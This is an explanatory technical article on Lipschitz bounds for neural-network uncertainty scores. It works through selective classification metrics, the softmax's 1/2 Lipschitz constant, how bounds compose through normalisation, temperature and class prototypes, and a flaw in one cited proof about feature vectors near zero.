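# Lipschitz uncertainty scores in neural networks: what they guarantee for ranking, rejection and robustness

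## What is an uncertainty score, and what does it mean for one to be Lipschitz?

A neural-network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. It can attach an uncertainty score to each prediction, a number that is meant to be higher when the prediction deserves less trust. Its operator can then act on the predictions with low scores and hand the others to a person or a slower model. An uncertainty score is Lipschitz if changing the input changes the score by at most a fixed constant times the size of the input change. The name comes from Rudolf Lipschitz, a German mathematician who first wrote down an inequality of this kind in 1864, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) recount in *Lipschitz Thinking*. Engineers want this property because networks can react strongly to changes too small to see, but a Lipschitz score can still be low for a wrong prediction.

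### From an input to a score

The classifier computes its answer in three stages. An encoder turns the input x into a feature vector h(x), a list of numbers that summarises the input. A linear layer multiplies the feature vector by a matrix of weights W, which gives one raw score per class, the logits z(x). The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

p_k(x) = exp(z_k(x)/τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j(x)/τ)

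The temperature τ equals 1 in a plain classifier. A smaller τ shifts more of the total probability to the class with the largest logit.

Take three classes, cat, dog and bird, and suppose the encoder turns a photograph into the feature vector (2, 1). Let the rows of W be (1, 0) for cat, (0, 1) for dog and (0.5, −1) for bird. The logits are then 2, 1 and 0, and at τ = 1 the softmax gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The classifier predicts cat. The largest of the three numbers is the maximum softmax probability, and the most common uncertainty score is one minus it:

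u(x) = 1 − max_k p_k(x)

Here u(x) = 0.335. With the same photograph and weights, setting τ = 0.5 raises the probability of cat to 0.867 and lowers the score to 0.133.

Other scores include the entropy of the softmax output and the distance from the feature vector to the centre of the predicted class. *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) presents a classifier whose encoder produces normalised feature vectors. The classifier computes class probabilities by comparing each vector with one learned prototype per class and applying a temperature.

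### Rejection, coverage and risk

The simplest way to use a score is to fix a threshold t, accept the prediction when u(x) ≤ t and reject it otherwise. Researchers also call this selective classification or abstention. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) traces it to a rule C. K. Chow published in 1957. Suppose an error has a loss of 1, a rejection has a loss of c and a correct answer has a loss of 0. Rejecting whenever the chance of error exceeds c then minimizes the expected loss. If softmax outputs were the true class probabilities, u(x) would be that chance, and t = c would be the right threshold.

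Softmax probabilities are usually not accurate estimates of the chance that a prediction is correct. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, and found that its maximum softmax probability averaged 80% on the images it got wrong. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average maximum probability of 91%. Even so, correct predictions tended to have higher maximum probabilities than wrong ones, which is enough for rejection. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, explained that the score needs to put predictions in the right order and that its absolute values matter little.

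Two quantities describe what a threshold does. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system predicts. Selective risk is the error rate among those inputs:

coverage(t) = (number of inputs with u ≤ t) / (number of inputs)

selective risk(t) = (number of errors with u ≤ t) / (number of inputs with u ≤ t)

If the system accepts nothing, the selective risk is undefined, and recording it as zero would be a mistake. The table lists eight invented predictions in order of score. Its last two columns give the coverage and selective risk when t equals that row's score.

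| u(x) | Prediction | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | correct | 1/8 | 0 |
| 0.05 | correct | 2/8 | 0 |
| 0.08 | wrong | 3/8 | 1/3 |
| 0.15 | correct | 4/8 | 1/4 |
| 0.22 | correct | 5/8 | 1/5 |
| 0.35 | wrong | 6/8 | 2/6 |
| 0.48 | correct | 7/8 | 2/7 |
| 0.60 | wrong | 8/8 | 3/8 |

With t = 0.30 the system accepts five predictions, one of them wrong, so coverage is 62.5% and selective risk is 20%. Without rejection the error rate would be 37.5%. A stricter threshold can raise selective risk. At t = 0.10 the system accepts only three predictions, and selective risk rises to 33% because the confident mistake at 0.08 is now one of three accepted predictions instead of one of five.

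The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) summarises the curve by the area under it, the AURC. For a finite list, this is the average of the selective risks over all thresholds, and lower is better. The AURC for the eight predictions is 0.222. Putting all three errors at the bottom of the list would reduce it to 0.103, the lowest value possible with three errors in eight predictions.

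The AUROC measures only the ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct prediction. The toy list has three errors and five correct predictions, which make fifteen pairs. The error has the higher score in eleven of them, so the AUROC is 11/15, or about 0.73. A perfect ranking scores 1. A tie counts as half a pair, as in the formula in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026). The AUROC can also measure how well a score detects unfamiliar inputs, with those inputs taking the place of the errors.

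Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, objected that AUROC ignores how often the classifier errs and that AURC puts too much weight on confident errors. The toy list supports the second objection, since the single error at 0.08 accounts for more than two thirds of the total area. The paper's alternative, the AUGRC, divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs instead of the number accepted. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the ranking of scoring methods on five of the paper's six datasets. AURC is still the usual choice, and *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) applies it unchanged to language models.

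In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10. It misclassified 708 of 10,000 test images. One minus the maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.923 and an AURC of 0.0086, where a perfect ordering of the same predictions would give about 0.0026. Only 8 of the errors were among the 5,000 most trusted predictions. Rejecting the 1,000 least trusted predictions removed 425 errors (60%) and cut the error rate from 7.1% to 3.1%. These figures come from one training run, but they fit the older results and show that a very simple score can be useful.

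### The Lipschitz condition

A threshold turns a numerical score into a yes-or-no decision. Suppose t = 0.30 and a scanner produces two images of the same patient that differ only by sensor noise too faint to see. If one image scores 0.25 and the other 0.45, the system reports a diagnosis for the first and calls a radiologist for the second. Invisible noise should not determine whether a radiologist is called. Brau and colleagues note that many trained networks change their predicted class under perturbations too small to be visible on a display. The softmax can add to the problem because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel pointed out, it uses the fast-growing exponential function, so small additions to the logits can change its output substantially.

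Write x′ for the perturbed input. The perturbation size is the length of the difference, ‖x′ − x‖, and ε denotes the largest size under consideration. A score u is Lipschitz if there is a number L such that

|u(x) − u(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant. For a differentiable score on a convex domain (one without gaps or dents), it equals the greatest length of the gradient, which is the score's steepest slope. A perturbation of size ε can change the score by at most Lε.

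If L = 2 and ε = 0.05, for example, a perturbation can change the score by at most 0.1. An input that scores 0.15 therefore stays between 0.05 and 0.25, so a system with threshold t = 0.30 will still accept it. This is a certificate, meaning a proof that a stated output, here the decision to accept, cannot change under any perturbation up to size ε. Trying a thousand perturbations and seeing no change would be evidence but not a certificate, because an untested perturbation might still change the decision. An input that scores 0.25 gets no certificate, because the bound allows its score to reach 0.35, which is above the threshold.

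The decision to accept or reject cannot be Lipschitz unless it is the same for every input, because it jumps as the score crosses t and a Lipschitz function has no jumps. Brau and colleagues make the same observation about the predicted class, which is why "Lipschitz classifier" means a classifier whose underlying scores are Lipschitz. If u is Lipschitz with constant L, a perturbation of size at most ε can change the decision only for inputs whose scores lie within Lε of t.

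A Lipschitz constant has meaning only relative to the norm used to measure the perturbation. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If each changes by 1/255, one step of an ordinary 8-bit display, the perturbation has size 0.004 in the maximum norm, which is the largest single change. In the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squares, it has size 0.217, about 55 times as much. A score with constant 1 in the Euclidean norm can therefore have a constant as large as 55 in the maximum norm. For this reason, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) allow different norms for input and output in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. The Euclidean norm is the default below.

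**Local and global constants.** The definition above is global because the same L must hold for every pair of inputs. A local constant covers only inputs within some radius of a given x, and it can be far smaller. The sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which a two-class softmax applies to the difference between its logits, has a global constant of 1/4, its steepest slope, reached at s = 0. Between s = 4 and s = 6, its constant is only about 0.018. *CalCErt* (2026), a method for medical image classifiers, uses local constants of the confidence to bound how much it can change near a given image.

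High confidence at x does not imply that the local Lipschitz constant there is small. A theorem in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proves this with a two-class example. The first logit is A at an input x₀ and falls by n per unit of distance in a fixed direction, while the second logit is always 0. The output at x₀ therefore depends on A but not on n. With A = 10 and n = 10,000, the maximum softmax probability at x₀ is 0.99995 and the uncertainty score is almost zero. A step of length 0.001 in that direction reduces the first logit to 0 and raises the score to 0.5.

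**Composition.** A network is a chain of functions, and Lipschitz constants multiply along the chain. If f has constant L_f and g has constant L_g, applying the definition twice gives

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(x′))‖ ≤ L_g · ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L_g · L_f · ‖x − x′‖.

So the Lipschitz constant of a composed function is at most the product of the constants of its parts. For a linear layer, the constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The matrix W in the cat, dog and bird example has spectral norm 1.5. If the encoder has constant 4, the logits have constant at most 4 × 1.5 = 6. The remaining steps, softmax and maximum, have small constants.

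The product of the layers' constants is only an upper bound, and it can be much larger than the network's true constant. If one layer stretches the first coordinate tenfold and shrinks the second to a tenth, and the next layer does the reverse, each has constant 10 and the product is 100. But together the two layers leave every vector unchanged, so their combined constant is 1. Multiplying the constants assumes that each layer stretches most in the direction that the previous layer stretched most. Brau and colleagues therefore call the bound overly pessimistic for ordinary trained networks.

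### Stable scores and correct scores

A score that equals 0.3 for every input, u(x) = 0.3, has a Lipschitz constant of 0, the best possible value, and no perturbation can change it. But it is useless because it can't separate correct predictions from wrong ones. A threshold of 0.3 or above accepts every prediction, and a lower one rejects them all. All pairs are tied, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as for coin tosses. On the eight predictions in the table, its AURC with ties in random order is 0.375, which is the error rate without rejection.

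Dividing any score by 1,000 divides its Lipschitz constant by 1,000 but leaves the ranking, the AUROC and the AURC unchanged. A small constant is therefore informative only relative to the spread of the scores and the position of the threshold. A score that equals 1 on every error and 0 on every correct prediction has an AUROC of 1, but it need not be Lipschitz, because it jumps wherever a correct prediction borders on a wrong one.

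We can therefore ask whether an uncertainty score changes little when the input barely changes, and whether it is high on errors. The Lipschitz condition addresses only the first question, because its definition does not involve true labels. Brau and colleagues make the same point about certificates for the predicted class: if a network is confidently wrong at x and has a certificate there, it is confidently wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood.

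In practice, unstable predictions might still tend to be the wrong ones. Kalita and Singh (2026) tested a version of this idea in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* They applied six mild changes to each image, such as a slight rotation or blur, and scored how consistent the predicted label and its confidence remained. On clean images, this score detected errors less well than the maximum softmax probability in every family of models. For pretrained convolutional networks with frozen weights, the gap was 0.057 in AUROC. Among images with about the same margin between the two largest logits, how much the logits moved predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than chance. On a retinal imaging task, many of the wrong predictions were stable. Consistency did add information on images with noise-type corruptions, where the softmax output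 is misleading. The test covered only a few mild changes, not the worst case that a Lipschitz constant covers, but the results on clean images give little reason to expect stability to indicate correctness.

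## How does a bound on the encoder pass through softmax and the maximum?

A Lipschitz constant for the encoder limits how far the feature vector can move when the input changes. The uncertainty score comes several steps later, and each step can enlarge or shrink the movement. In a classifier that compares features with class prototypes, the constants of these steps combine to

L_u ≤ L_encoder / (2τr)

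L_u and L_encoder are the Lipschitz constants of the score and the encoder, τ is the temperature, and r is a lower bound on the length of the feature vectors. The number of classes does not appear in the formula.

### The prototype classifier

VOLTA, the classifier of Ray and Srivastava, starts from a ResNet-18 with fixed weights, trained beforehand on the 1.28 million photographs of ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 image first grows from 32×32 to 224×224 pixels, and the ResNet turns it into 512 numbers. Two trainable layers then reduce these to 256, with a shortcut that adds a linear projection of the original 512. "Encoder" here means the whole chain from the image to these 256 numbers, which form the feature vector h(x). The remaining steps are short:

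ĥ(x) = h(x) / ‖h(x)‖

z_k(x) = w_k · ĥ(x)

p(x) = softmax(z(x)/τ)

u(x) = 1 − max_k p_k(x)

The classifier learns a prototype vector w_k for each class k and keeps it at length 1. The dot product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, so every logit lies between −1 and 1.

Ray and Srivastava fit the temperature for VOLTA's reported probabilities on validation data, but use a fixed τ = 0.1 for its uncertainty score. The predicted class is the same at both temperatures, because dividing all logits by a positive number does not reorder them. The score needs a small temperature because the logits are cosines, which lie between −1 and 1. Suppose there are ten classes, and the feature vector points in the same direction as its own class's prototype and is orthogonal to the other nine. At τ = 1 the maximum softmax probability is only 0.232, so the uncertainty score is 0.768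 even with this exact match. At τ = 0.1 the probability is 0.9996 and the score is 0.0004.

In a toy version with two-dimensional features, the prototypes are (1, 0) for cat, (0, 1) for dog and (−1, 0) for bird, and the feature vector is (0.4, 0.3), which has length 0.5. Scaling it to unit length gives (0.8, 0.6), so the logits are 0.8, 0.6 and −0.8. Dividing them by 0.1 gives 8, 6 and −8. The softmax then gives cat a probability of 0.881, so the uncertainty score is 0.119.

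Ray and Srivastava assert that u is Lipschitz as part of a theorem about rejection. Their proof relies on the softmax and the maximum being Lipschitz but gives no constants, so the size of the bound has to be calculated separately.

### Scaling features to unit length

Let a and b be two feature vectors, and let â and b̂ be the same vectors scaled to length 1. Expanding the squares confirms that

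‖a − b‖² = (‖a‖ − ‖b‖)² + ‖a‖ · ‖b‖ · ‖â − b̂‖²

The first term on the right is the difference in length, and the second comes from the difference in direction. Dropping the first term gives

‖â − b̂‖ ≤ ‖a − b‖ / √(‖a‖ · ‖b‖) ≤ ‖a − b‖ / r

if both vectors have length at least r. Normalisation therefore contributes a factor of 1/r. The assumption about r is a real one, since a feature vector close to zero would break it.

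The derivative leads to the same factor. Ray and Srivastava calculate it as (I − ĥĥᵀ)/‖h‖, where I is the identity matrix. The matrix in brackets removes any movement along ĥ, because lengthening a vector does not change its direction, and leaves perpendicular movement unchanged. Dividing by ‖h‖ then magnifies the perpendicular movement if h is shorter than 1. At length 0.5, the factor is 2. A complete proof still needs the earlier identity, because the set of vectors with length at least r has a hole in the middle and so is not convex. On such a set, the steepest slope need not equal the Lipschitz constant.

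### Prototypes and temperature

Each logit is the dot product of ĥ with a unit vector, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it changes by at most the distance ĥ moves. If ĥ moves by 0.02, no logit changes by more than 0.02, regardless of the number of classes. Dividing the logits by the temperature τ multiplies this limit by 1/τ, so at τ = 0.1 no scaled logit changes by more than 0.2.

This step measures the movement of the features in the Euclidean norm and the change in the logits in the maximum norm, so the next step has to start from the maximum norm.

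### The softmax

Write s for the scaled logits z/τ. The logarithm of a softmax probability is ln p_i = s_i − ln Σ_j exp(s_j). Differentiating with respect to s_j and multiplying by p_i gives

∂p_i/∂s_j = p_i(1 − p_i) if i = j, and −p_i p_j otherwise.

The table of all these derivatives is the Jacobian matrix, diag(p) − ppᵀ, where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points* (2026) calls this formula classical. For the photograph in the first section, with probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 for cat, dog and bird, the Jacobian is

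| | Cat logit | Dog logit | Bird logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat probability | 0.223 | −0.163 | −0.060 |
| Dog probability | −0.163 | 0.185 | −0.022 |
| Bird probability | −0.060 | −0.022 | 0.082 |

Each row adds up to zero, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged.

Suppose every scaled logit may change by at most a small amount δ. The worst case for the cat probability is that its own logit falls by δ while the other two rise by δ. To first order, the probability then falls by δ times the sum of the absolute values in its row, which is 0.445. In general the sum for row i is

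p_i(1 − p_i) + Σ_{j≠i} p_i p_j = 2p_i(1 − p_i) ≤ 1/2

since the probabilities other than p_i add up to 1 − p_i, and p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4. This limit holds at every point, and all logit vectors together form a convex set, so it also holds for large changes. In the maximum norm, the softmax has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/2.

Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved the same constant for a whole family of norms. For any q ≥ 1, the q-norm of a vector is (Σ|v_i|^q)^(1/q). The Euclidean norm is the case q = 2, and the maximum norm is the limit as q grows. (The usual letter is p, which here stands for probabilities.) For q = 1, the norm of a matrix is its largest column sum of absolute values. The Jacobian is symmetric, so this is again at most 1/2. Nair then used an interpolation inequality,

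‖A‖_q ≤ ‖A‖_1^(1/q) · ‖A‖_∞^(1−1/q)

When both norms on the right are at most 1/2, so is the norm on the left.

For the Euclidean norm there is also a proof from statistics, which Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, gives in full. For any vector v of length 1,

vᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)v = Σ p_i v_i² − (Σ p_i v_i)²

The right-hand side is the variance of a random number that equals v_i with probability p_i. The variance of a random number confined to an interval is at most a quarter of the interval's squared width. Any two coordinates of a unit vector differ by at most √2, so the variance here is at most 2/4 = 1/2.

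No constant smaller than 1/2 works for all inputs. In the maximum norm, the local Lipschitz constant of the softmax equals 1/2 whenever some class has probability exactly 1/2. In the Euclidean norm with three or more classes, it only approaches 1/2, as two classes each approach probability 1/2. Nair tested ten logits, two of them 0 and the other eight −20, and found a ratio of output change to input change of 0.49999995.

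Nair lists nine earlier works that assumed a Lipschitz constant of 1 for softmax, which is valid but twice as large as the necessary 1/2. Another paper reported 1/4, which is too small to be valid. One quarter is the maximum rate at which a probability changes with its own logit when the other logits are fixed, but a perturbation can change those logits too.

Nair also measured how closely real networks approach the limit of 1/2, by adding small random perturbations to a softmax's inputs and taking the ratio of the change in output to the change in input. In the softmax that language models use to decide how much weight each word gives to the others, the largest ratios were 0.4999 for GPT-2 and 0.4995 for Qwen3-8B. On the class logits of a ResNet-50, the ratios stayed well below 1/2 across 25,000 images. Random perturbations rarely point in the worst direction, so the ResNet-50 result does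 not rule out larger ratios under deliberate ones. But the softmax, like the sigmoid, is flatter where predictions are confident. At p = 0.99, the row sum 2p(1 − p) is about 0.02.

### The maximum and the complete bound

When several numbers change, their maximum changes by no more than the largest individual change. Suppose no probability changes by more than δ, and let class i have the largest probability before the change. Afterwards p_i is at least its old value minus δ, so the maximum falls by at most δ. The same argument with "before" and "after" swapped shows that the maximum rises by at most δ. Subtracting the maximum from 1 to get u reverses the direction of the change but keeps its size, so u also changes by at most δ. This bound holds even when the predicted class changes, because the argument does not require the same class to keep the largest probability.

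All the factors are now available:

| Step | Factor | Value in the example | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | L_encoder | 1 | 1 |
| Scaling to unit length | 1/r | 2 | 2 |
| Dot products with unit prototypes | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Division by the temperature | 1/τ | 10 | 20 |
| Softmax | 1/2 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Maximum, subtracted from 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

With L_encoder = 1, r = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, the score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 10. The older softmax constant of 1 would give a bound of 20.

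Some classifiers reach this value. Suppose two classes have opposite prototypes, (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The feature vector (0, 0.5) is equally far from both and scores 0.5. Moving it by 0.01 to (0.01, 0.5) changes the score by 0.0987, close to the bound of 0.1. A softmax constant of 1/4 would give a bound of only 0.05, so that constant is too small.

A constant of 10 is large for a score that, with ten classes, can only lie between 0 and 0.9. Once the perturbation reaches a size of 0.09, the bound allows any score. Changing every number in a CIFAR-10 image by one step gives a perturbation of size 0.217, more than twice that. An encoder constant of 1 is also optimistic for VOLTA, because enlarging the image to 224×224 pixels can by itself multiply Euclidean distances by 7.

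The bound depends on L_encoder and r only through the ratio L_encoder/r. Doubling every feature vector doubles both and leaves the bound unchanged, because normalisation discards the length. A small L_encoder therefore does not guarantee a small bound if the feature vectors are also short.

Raising the temperature τ from 0.1 to 1 would similarly cut the bound from 10 to 1, but it would also bring the scores closer together, as in the ten-class example where the ideal input scored 0.768. *LiST* (2026), a method for training robust and calibrated networks, treats the encoder constant and the temperature as two ways of setting one ratio, since dividing logits with constant L by a temperature T gives logits with constant L/T. Networks with the same ratio can still differ in accuracy. In *LiST*'s comparison, a network trained with a constant of 1 was much less accurate than one trained with a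 constant of 32. Changing the temperature after training cannot fix the lower accuracy, because it never changes the predicted class.

### What the spectral norm of the prototypes would give

A more routine derivation stays in the Euclidean norm throughout. It stacks the prototypes as the rows of a matrix W and multiplies by the spectral norm ‖W‖. The result is

L_u ≤ ‖W‖ · L_encoder / (2τr)

For K unit prototypes, ‖W‖ lies between 1 and √K. It equals 1 when the prototypes are all at right angles and √K when they are all identical. With 100 classes, √K is 10, so the bound of 10 could become 100.

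This version is looser, and it can grow as the prototypes become more alike, even though the softmax output then becomes less sensitive to the feature vector. If the prototypes are nearly identical, moving the feature vector towards them raises all the logits by nearly the same amount. The Euclidean norm counts this as a large change, but the softmax cancels any shift common to all the logits. Its output depends only on the differences between logits, which depend on the distances between prototypes.

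A sharper bound uses those distances. The gradient of p_i with respect to ĥ is

(p_i/τ) · Σ_j p_j (w_i − w_j)

If no two prototypes are more than D apart, the length of this gradient is at most p_i(1 − p_i)D/τ, which is at most D/(4τ). Hence

L_u ≤ D · L_encoder / (4τr)

Two unit vectors are at most 2 apart, and setting D = 2 recovers the general formula. The table compares the two approaches for L_encoder = 1, r = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, when every pair of prototypes has the same cosine similarity.

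| Cosine between prototypes | Spectral norm, 10 classes | Spectral norm, 100 classes | Distance between prototypes, any number of classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 7.1 |
| 0.5 | 23.5 | 71.1 | 5.0 |
| 0.9 | 30.2 | 94.9 | 2.2 |

As the prototypes come closer together, the spectral-norm bound rises while the distance bound falls. The distances are also easy to compute from the trained prototypes, without any knowledge of the encoder.

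### A sharper bound for a given prediction

The constant of 10 has to cover the worst possible input, where two classes are tied. For a particular prediction with a known score, a tighter limit follows from the odds u/(1 − u). If c is the predicted class, the softmax formula gives

u/(1 − u) = Σ_{j≠c} exp(s_j − s_c)

If each scaled logit changes by at most η, each difference s_j − s_c changes by at most 2η, so the odds can grow or shrink by a factor of at most exp(2η). The same swap of "before" and "after" used for the maximum shows that this bound also holds if the top class changes.

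In the toy example, the cat image scored 0.119, or odds of 0.135. With L_encoder = 1, an input perturbation of size 0.01 changes each scaled logit by at most 0.2, so the odds can grow by a factor of at most exp(0.4) = 1.49. The new score is therefore at most 0.168, compared with 0.219 using the global constant. Turning the feature vector by 0.01 towards the dog prototype raises the score to 0.152.

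*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) applies the same principle to conformal prediction, a technique that outputs a set of labels with a chosen probability of containing the true one. It scores each candidate label by one minus its softmax probability. A softmax probability rises with its own logit and falls with every other, so its extreme values occur when each logit is at one end of its permitted range. Evaluating the score there gives tighter limits than the global constant, with no extra computation. The paper also replaces the softmax with a sigmoid of the label's own logit, which has a constant of 1/(4T) at temperature T. This is half the softmax's constant, because the sigmoid doesn't depend on the other logits. On CIFAR-10 the sigmoid made the label sets only slightly larger.

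### Constants for other scores

The same methods give Lipschitz constants for scores that engineers use other than the maximum softmax probability. The table gives these constants for the Euclidean norm. K is the number of classes, λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance matrix, and σ is the width of the Gaussian kernel. Scores based on logits are computed from the softmax inputs, after any division by the temperature.

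| Score | Computed from | Lipschitz constant | Where it is steepest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minus maximum softmax probability | logits | √2/4 ≈ 0.354 | two classes share the probability equally |
| Minus the margin between the top two logits | logits | √2 ≈ 1.414 | everywhere except at ties |
| Energy, −ln Σ exp(s_k) | logits | 1 | one class has nearly all the probability |
| Entropy of the softmax output | logits | between ¼ ln(K − 1) and 2 ln K | for large K, near the point where one class has about half the probability and the others share the rest |
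| Distance to the nearest reference point | features | 1 | everywhere except at reference points and ties |
| Mahalanobis distance | features | 1/√λ_min | along the direction of least variance |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | features | none | ever steeper with distance |
| One minus Gaussian kernel | features | 0.607/σ | at distance σ from the centre |

The first entry is smaller than 1/2 because the score uses only one of the softmax probabilities. The gradient of p_i has length at most √2 · p_i(1 − p_i), which is never more than √2/4.

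**Margin.** The margin changes fastest when the top logit rises and the second falls by the same amount. Its gradient has one entry of 1 and one of −1, so the gradient's length is √2 and the margin changes by at most √2 times the distance the logits move. In their recorded logits, Kalita and Singh found that the largest ratio between the two changes was 1.414. They note that because the inequality is a theorem, this agreement confirms only that they recorded and processed the logits correctly.

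**Energy.** The gradient of the energy is minus the vector of softmax probabilities, which has length at most 1. Unlike the softmax scores, the energy changes when all logits rise by the same amount.

**Entropy.** The entropy H = −Σ p_j ln p_j has derivative −p_j(ln p_j + H) with respect to s_j. The absolute values of these derivatives add up to at most Σ p_j(−ln p_j + H) = 2H ≤ 2 ln K, which gives the upper limit in the table. The lower limit comes from giving one class probability 1/2 and spreading the rest evenly over the others. The gradient then has length 0.58 with ten classes and 1.73 with a thousand, so the Lipschitz constant does grow with the logarithm of K.

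A published result on a related function also bounds the entropy's Lipschitz constant, but more loosely. The entropy is the log-sum-exp of the logits minus their softmax-weighted mean, and *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing* (2025) proves that the weighted mean of N values has a constant of at most √N(1 + ln N). For a thousand classes, the entropy's constant is then at most 251, while the direct calculation gives 13.8.

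**Distances.** By the triangle inequality, moving a feature vector by some distance changes its distance to any fixed point by at most that much. The minimum over many reference points inherits the limit, by the same argument as for the maximum. The Mahalanobis distance first rescales the features so that directions in which the training data vary little count for more:

d(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

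Here μ is a class mean and Σ is the covariance matrix. The rescaling stretches the direction of least variance by 1/√λ_min. In their benchmark, Ray and Srivastava add 10⁻⁶ to the diagonal of Σ, so if some feature never varies in the training data, λ_min is 10⁻⁶ and the Lipschitz constant of the rescaling is 1,000.

Their Mahalanobis score is the squared distance. Its gradient is 2Σ⁻¹(h − μ), which grows in proportion to the distance from the mean, so no single Lipschitz constant covers all feature vectors. If the features stay within a fixed distance R of the mean, a constant does exist and is at most 2R/λ_min. The unsquared distance puts all inputs in the same order and so has the same AUROC. For another classifier in the benchmark, Ray and Srivastava detect unfamiliar inputs with the inverse of the margin, whose slope grows without bound as the margin approaches zero. The negative of the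 margin ranks the inputs identically and has a Lipschitz constant of √2. Rewriting a score can therefore change whether it is Lipschitz without changing the ranking.

The **Gaussian kernel** score is 1 − exp(−d²/(2σ²)), where d is the distance to a class centre or training point. Its slope, (d/σ²)exp(−d²/(2σ²)), is zero at d = 0, peaks at 0.607/σ when d = σ, and falls back toward zero as d increases further. The score ranks inputs in the same order as d, but very distant inputs all score close to 1 and differ by tiny amounts.

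Multiplying a feature-based constant by L_encoder, or by L_encoder/r if the score uses features scaled to unit length, gives a bound with respect to the input. For logit-based scores in the prototype classifier, the maximum norm again avoids any dependence on the prototype matrix. In that norm, the margin has a constant of 2 and the energy has a constant of 1. Each scaled logit in the running example changes by at most 20 per unit of input, so the bounds are 40 for the margin and 20 for the energy. Both exceed the softmax score's bound of 10, but the units differ. Scaled logits run from −10 to 10, so the margin can be as large as 20, and the ratio of its bound to its range is 40/20 = 2. The margin is therefore steadier relative to its range than the softmax score, which has a ratio of 10/0.9 ≈ 11 with ten classes.

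## What happens when the feature vector is close to zero?

Scaling feature vectors to unit length can multiply the distance between them by up to 1/r, where r is a positive lower bound on their length. Without such a bound, scaling has no Lipschitz constant. For any δ > 0, the vectors (δ, 0) and (−δ, 0) are 2δ apart, but scaling turns them into (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which are 2 apart. Scaling therefore multiplies their distance by 1/δ, which grows without limit as δ shrinks.

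The uncertainty score has the same problem. In the toy classifier with prototypes (1, 0) for cat, (0, 1) for dog and (−1, 0) for bird, the feature vector (0.001, 0) has a score of 0.00005 at τ = 0.1. Moving it by 0.001 to (0.001, 0.001) puts it exactly between cat and dog and raises the score to 0.5. Moving the original vector by 0.002 to (−0.001, 0) changes the prediction from cat to bird, again with a score of 0.00005. Near the origin, two feature vectors can be arbitrarily close together and still get different predictions, both with low uncertainty.

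### A geometric proof of the factor 1/r

The factor 1/r also follows from a geometric argument, which has the advantage that it extends to vectors shorter than r. Take the ball of radius r around the origin, and let P(v) be the point of the ball closest to v. For a vector of length at least r, that point lies on the surface in the same direction as v, so

v/‖v‖ = P(v)/r

It remains to show that P never increases distances. Let p = P(a) and q = P(b). The ball is convex, so it contains the whole segment from p to q, and no point of that segment is closer to a than p. The direction from p to q therefore cannot point towards a, which means that (a − p)·(q − p) ≤ 0. By the same reasoning, (b − q)·(p − q) ≤ 0. Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

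‖p − q‖² ≤ (a − b)·(p − q) ≤ ‖a − b‖ · ‖p − q‖

and so ‖p − q‖ ≤ ‖a − b‖. Dividing by r gives normalisation a constant of 1/r on all vectors of length at least r. No smaller constant works, because any two vectors of length exactly r reach it.

### Where a lower bound can come from

In their proof that VOLTA's score is Lipschitz, Ray and Srivastava state that normalisation is Lipschitz on any domain that excludes the origin. They add that the feature vectors stay away from the origin because the inputs are bounded and the network is Lipschitz. Both statements are wrong. Excluding only the origin still leaves the pairs (δ, 0) and (−δ, 0) for every positive δ. And bounded inputs and a Lipschitz network limit the length from above:

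‖h(x)‖ ≤ ‖h(x₀)‖ + L_encoder · ‖x − x₀‖

Bounded inputs and a bounded Lipschitz constant do not prevent the feature vector from being close to zero. For example, the one-layer network h(x) = x − (0.5, 0.5) takes two pixel values between 0 and 1 and has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it maps the uniform grey image (0.5, 0.5) to zero. The images (0.51, 0.5) and (0.49, 0.5) are 0.02 apart, yet their normalised features point in opposite directions.

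A correct condition is that the encoder is continuous and never outputs zero on a compact set of inputs (one that is closed and bounded, such as all images with pixel values from 0 to 1). A continuous function on a compact set attains its minimum, so the shortest feature vector has a positive length r. Ray and Srivastava already assume a compact input space, so their proof lacks only the assumption that the output is never zero. But this argument doesn't show how large r is. If r were 10⁻⁹, the score would still be Lipschitz, but its constant would be too large to be useful.

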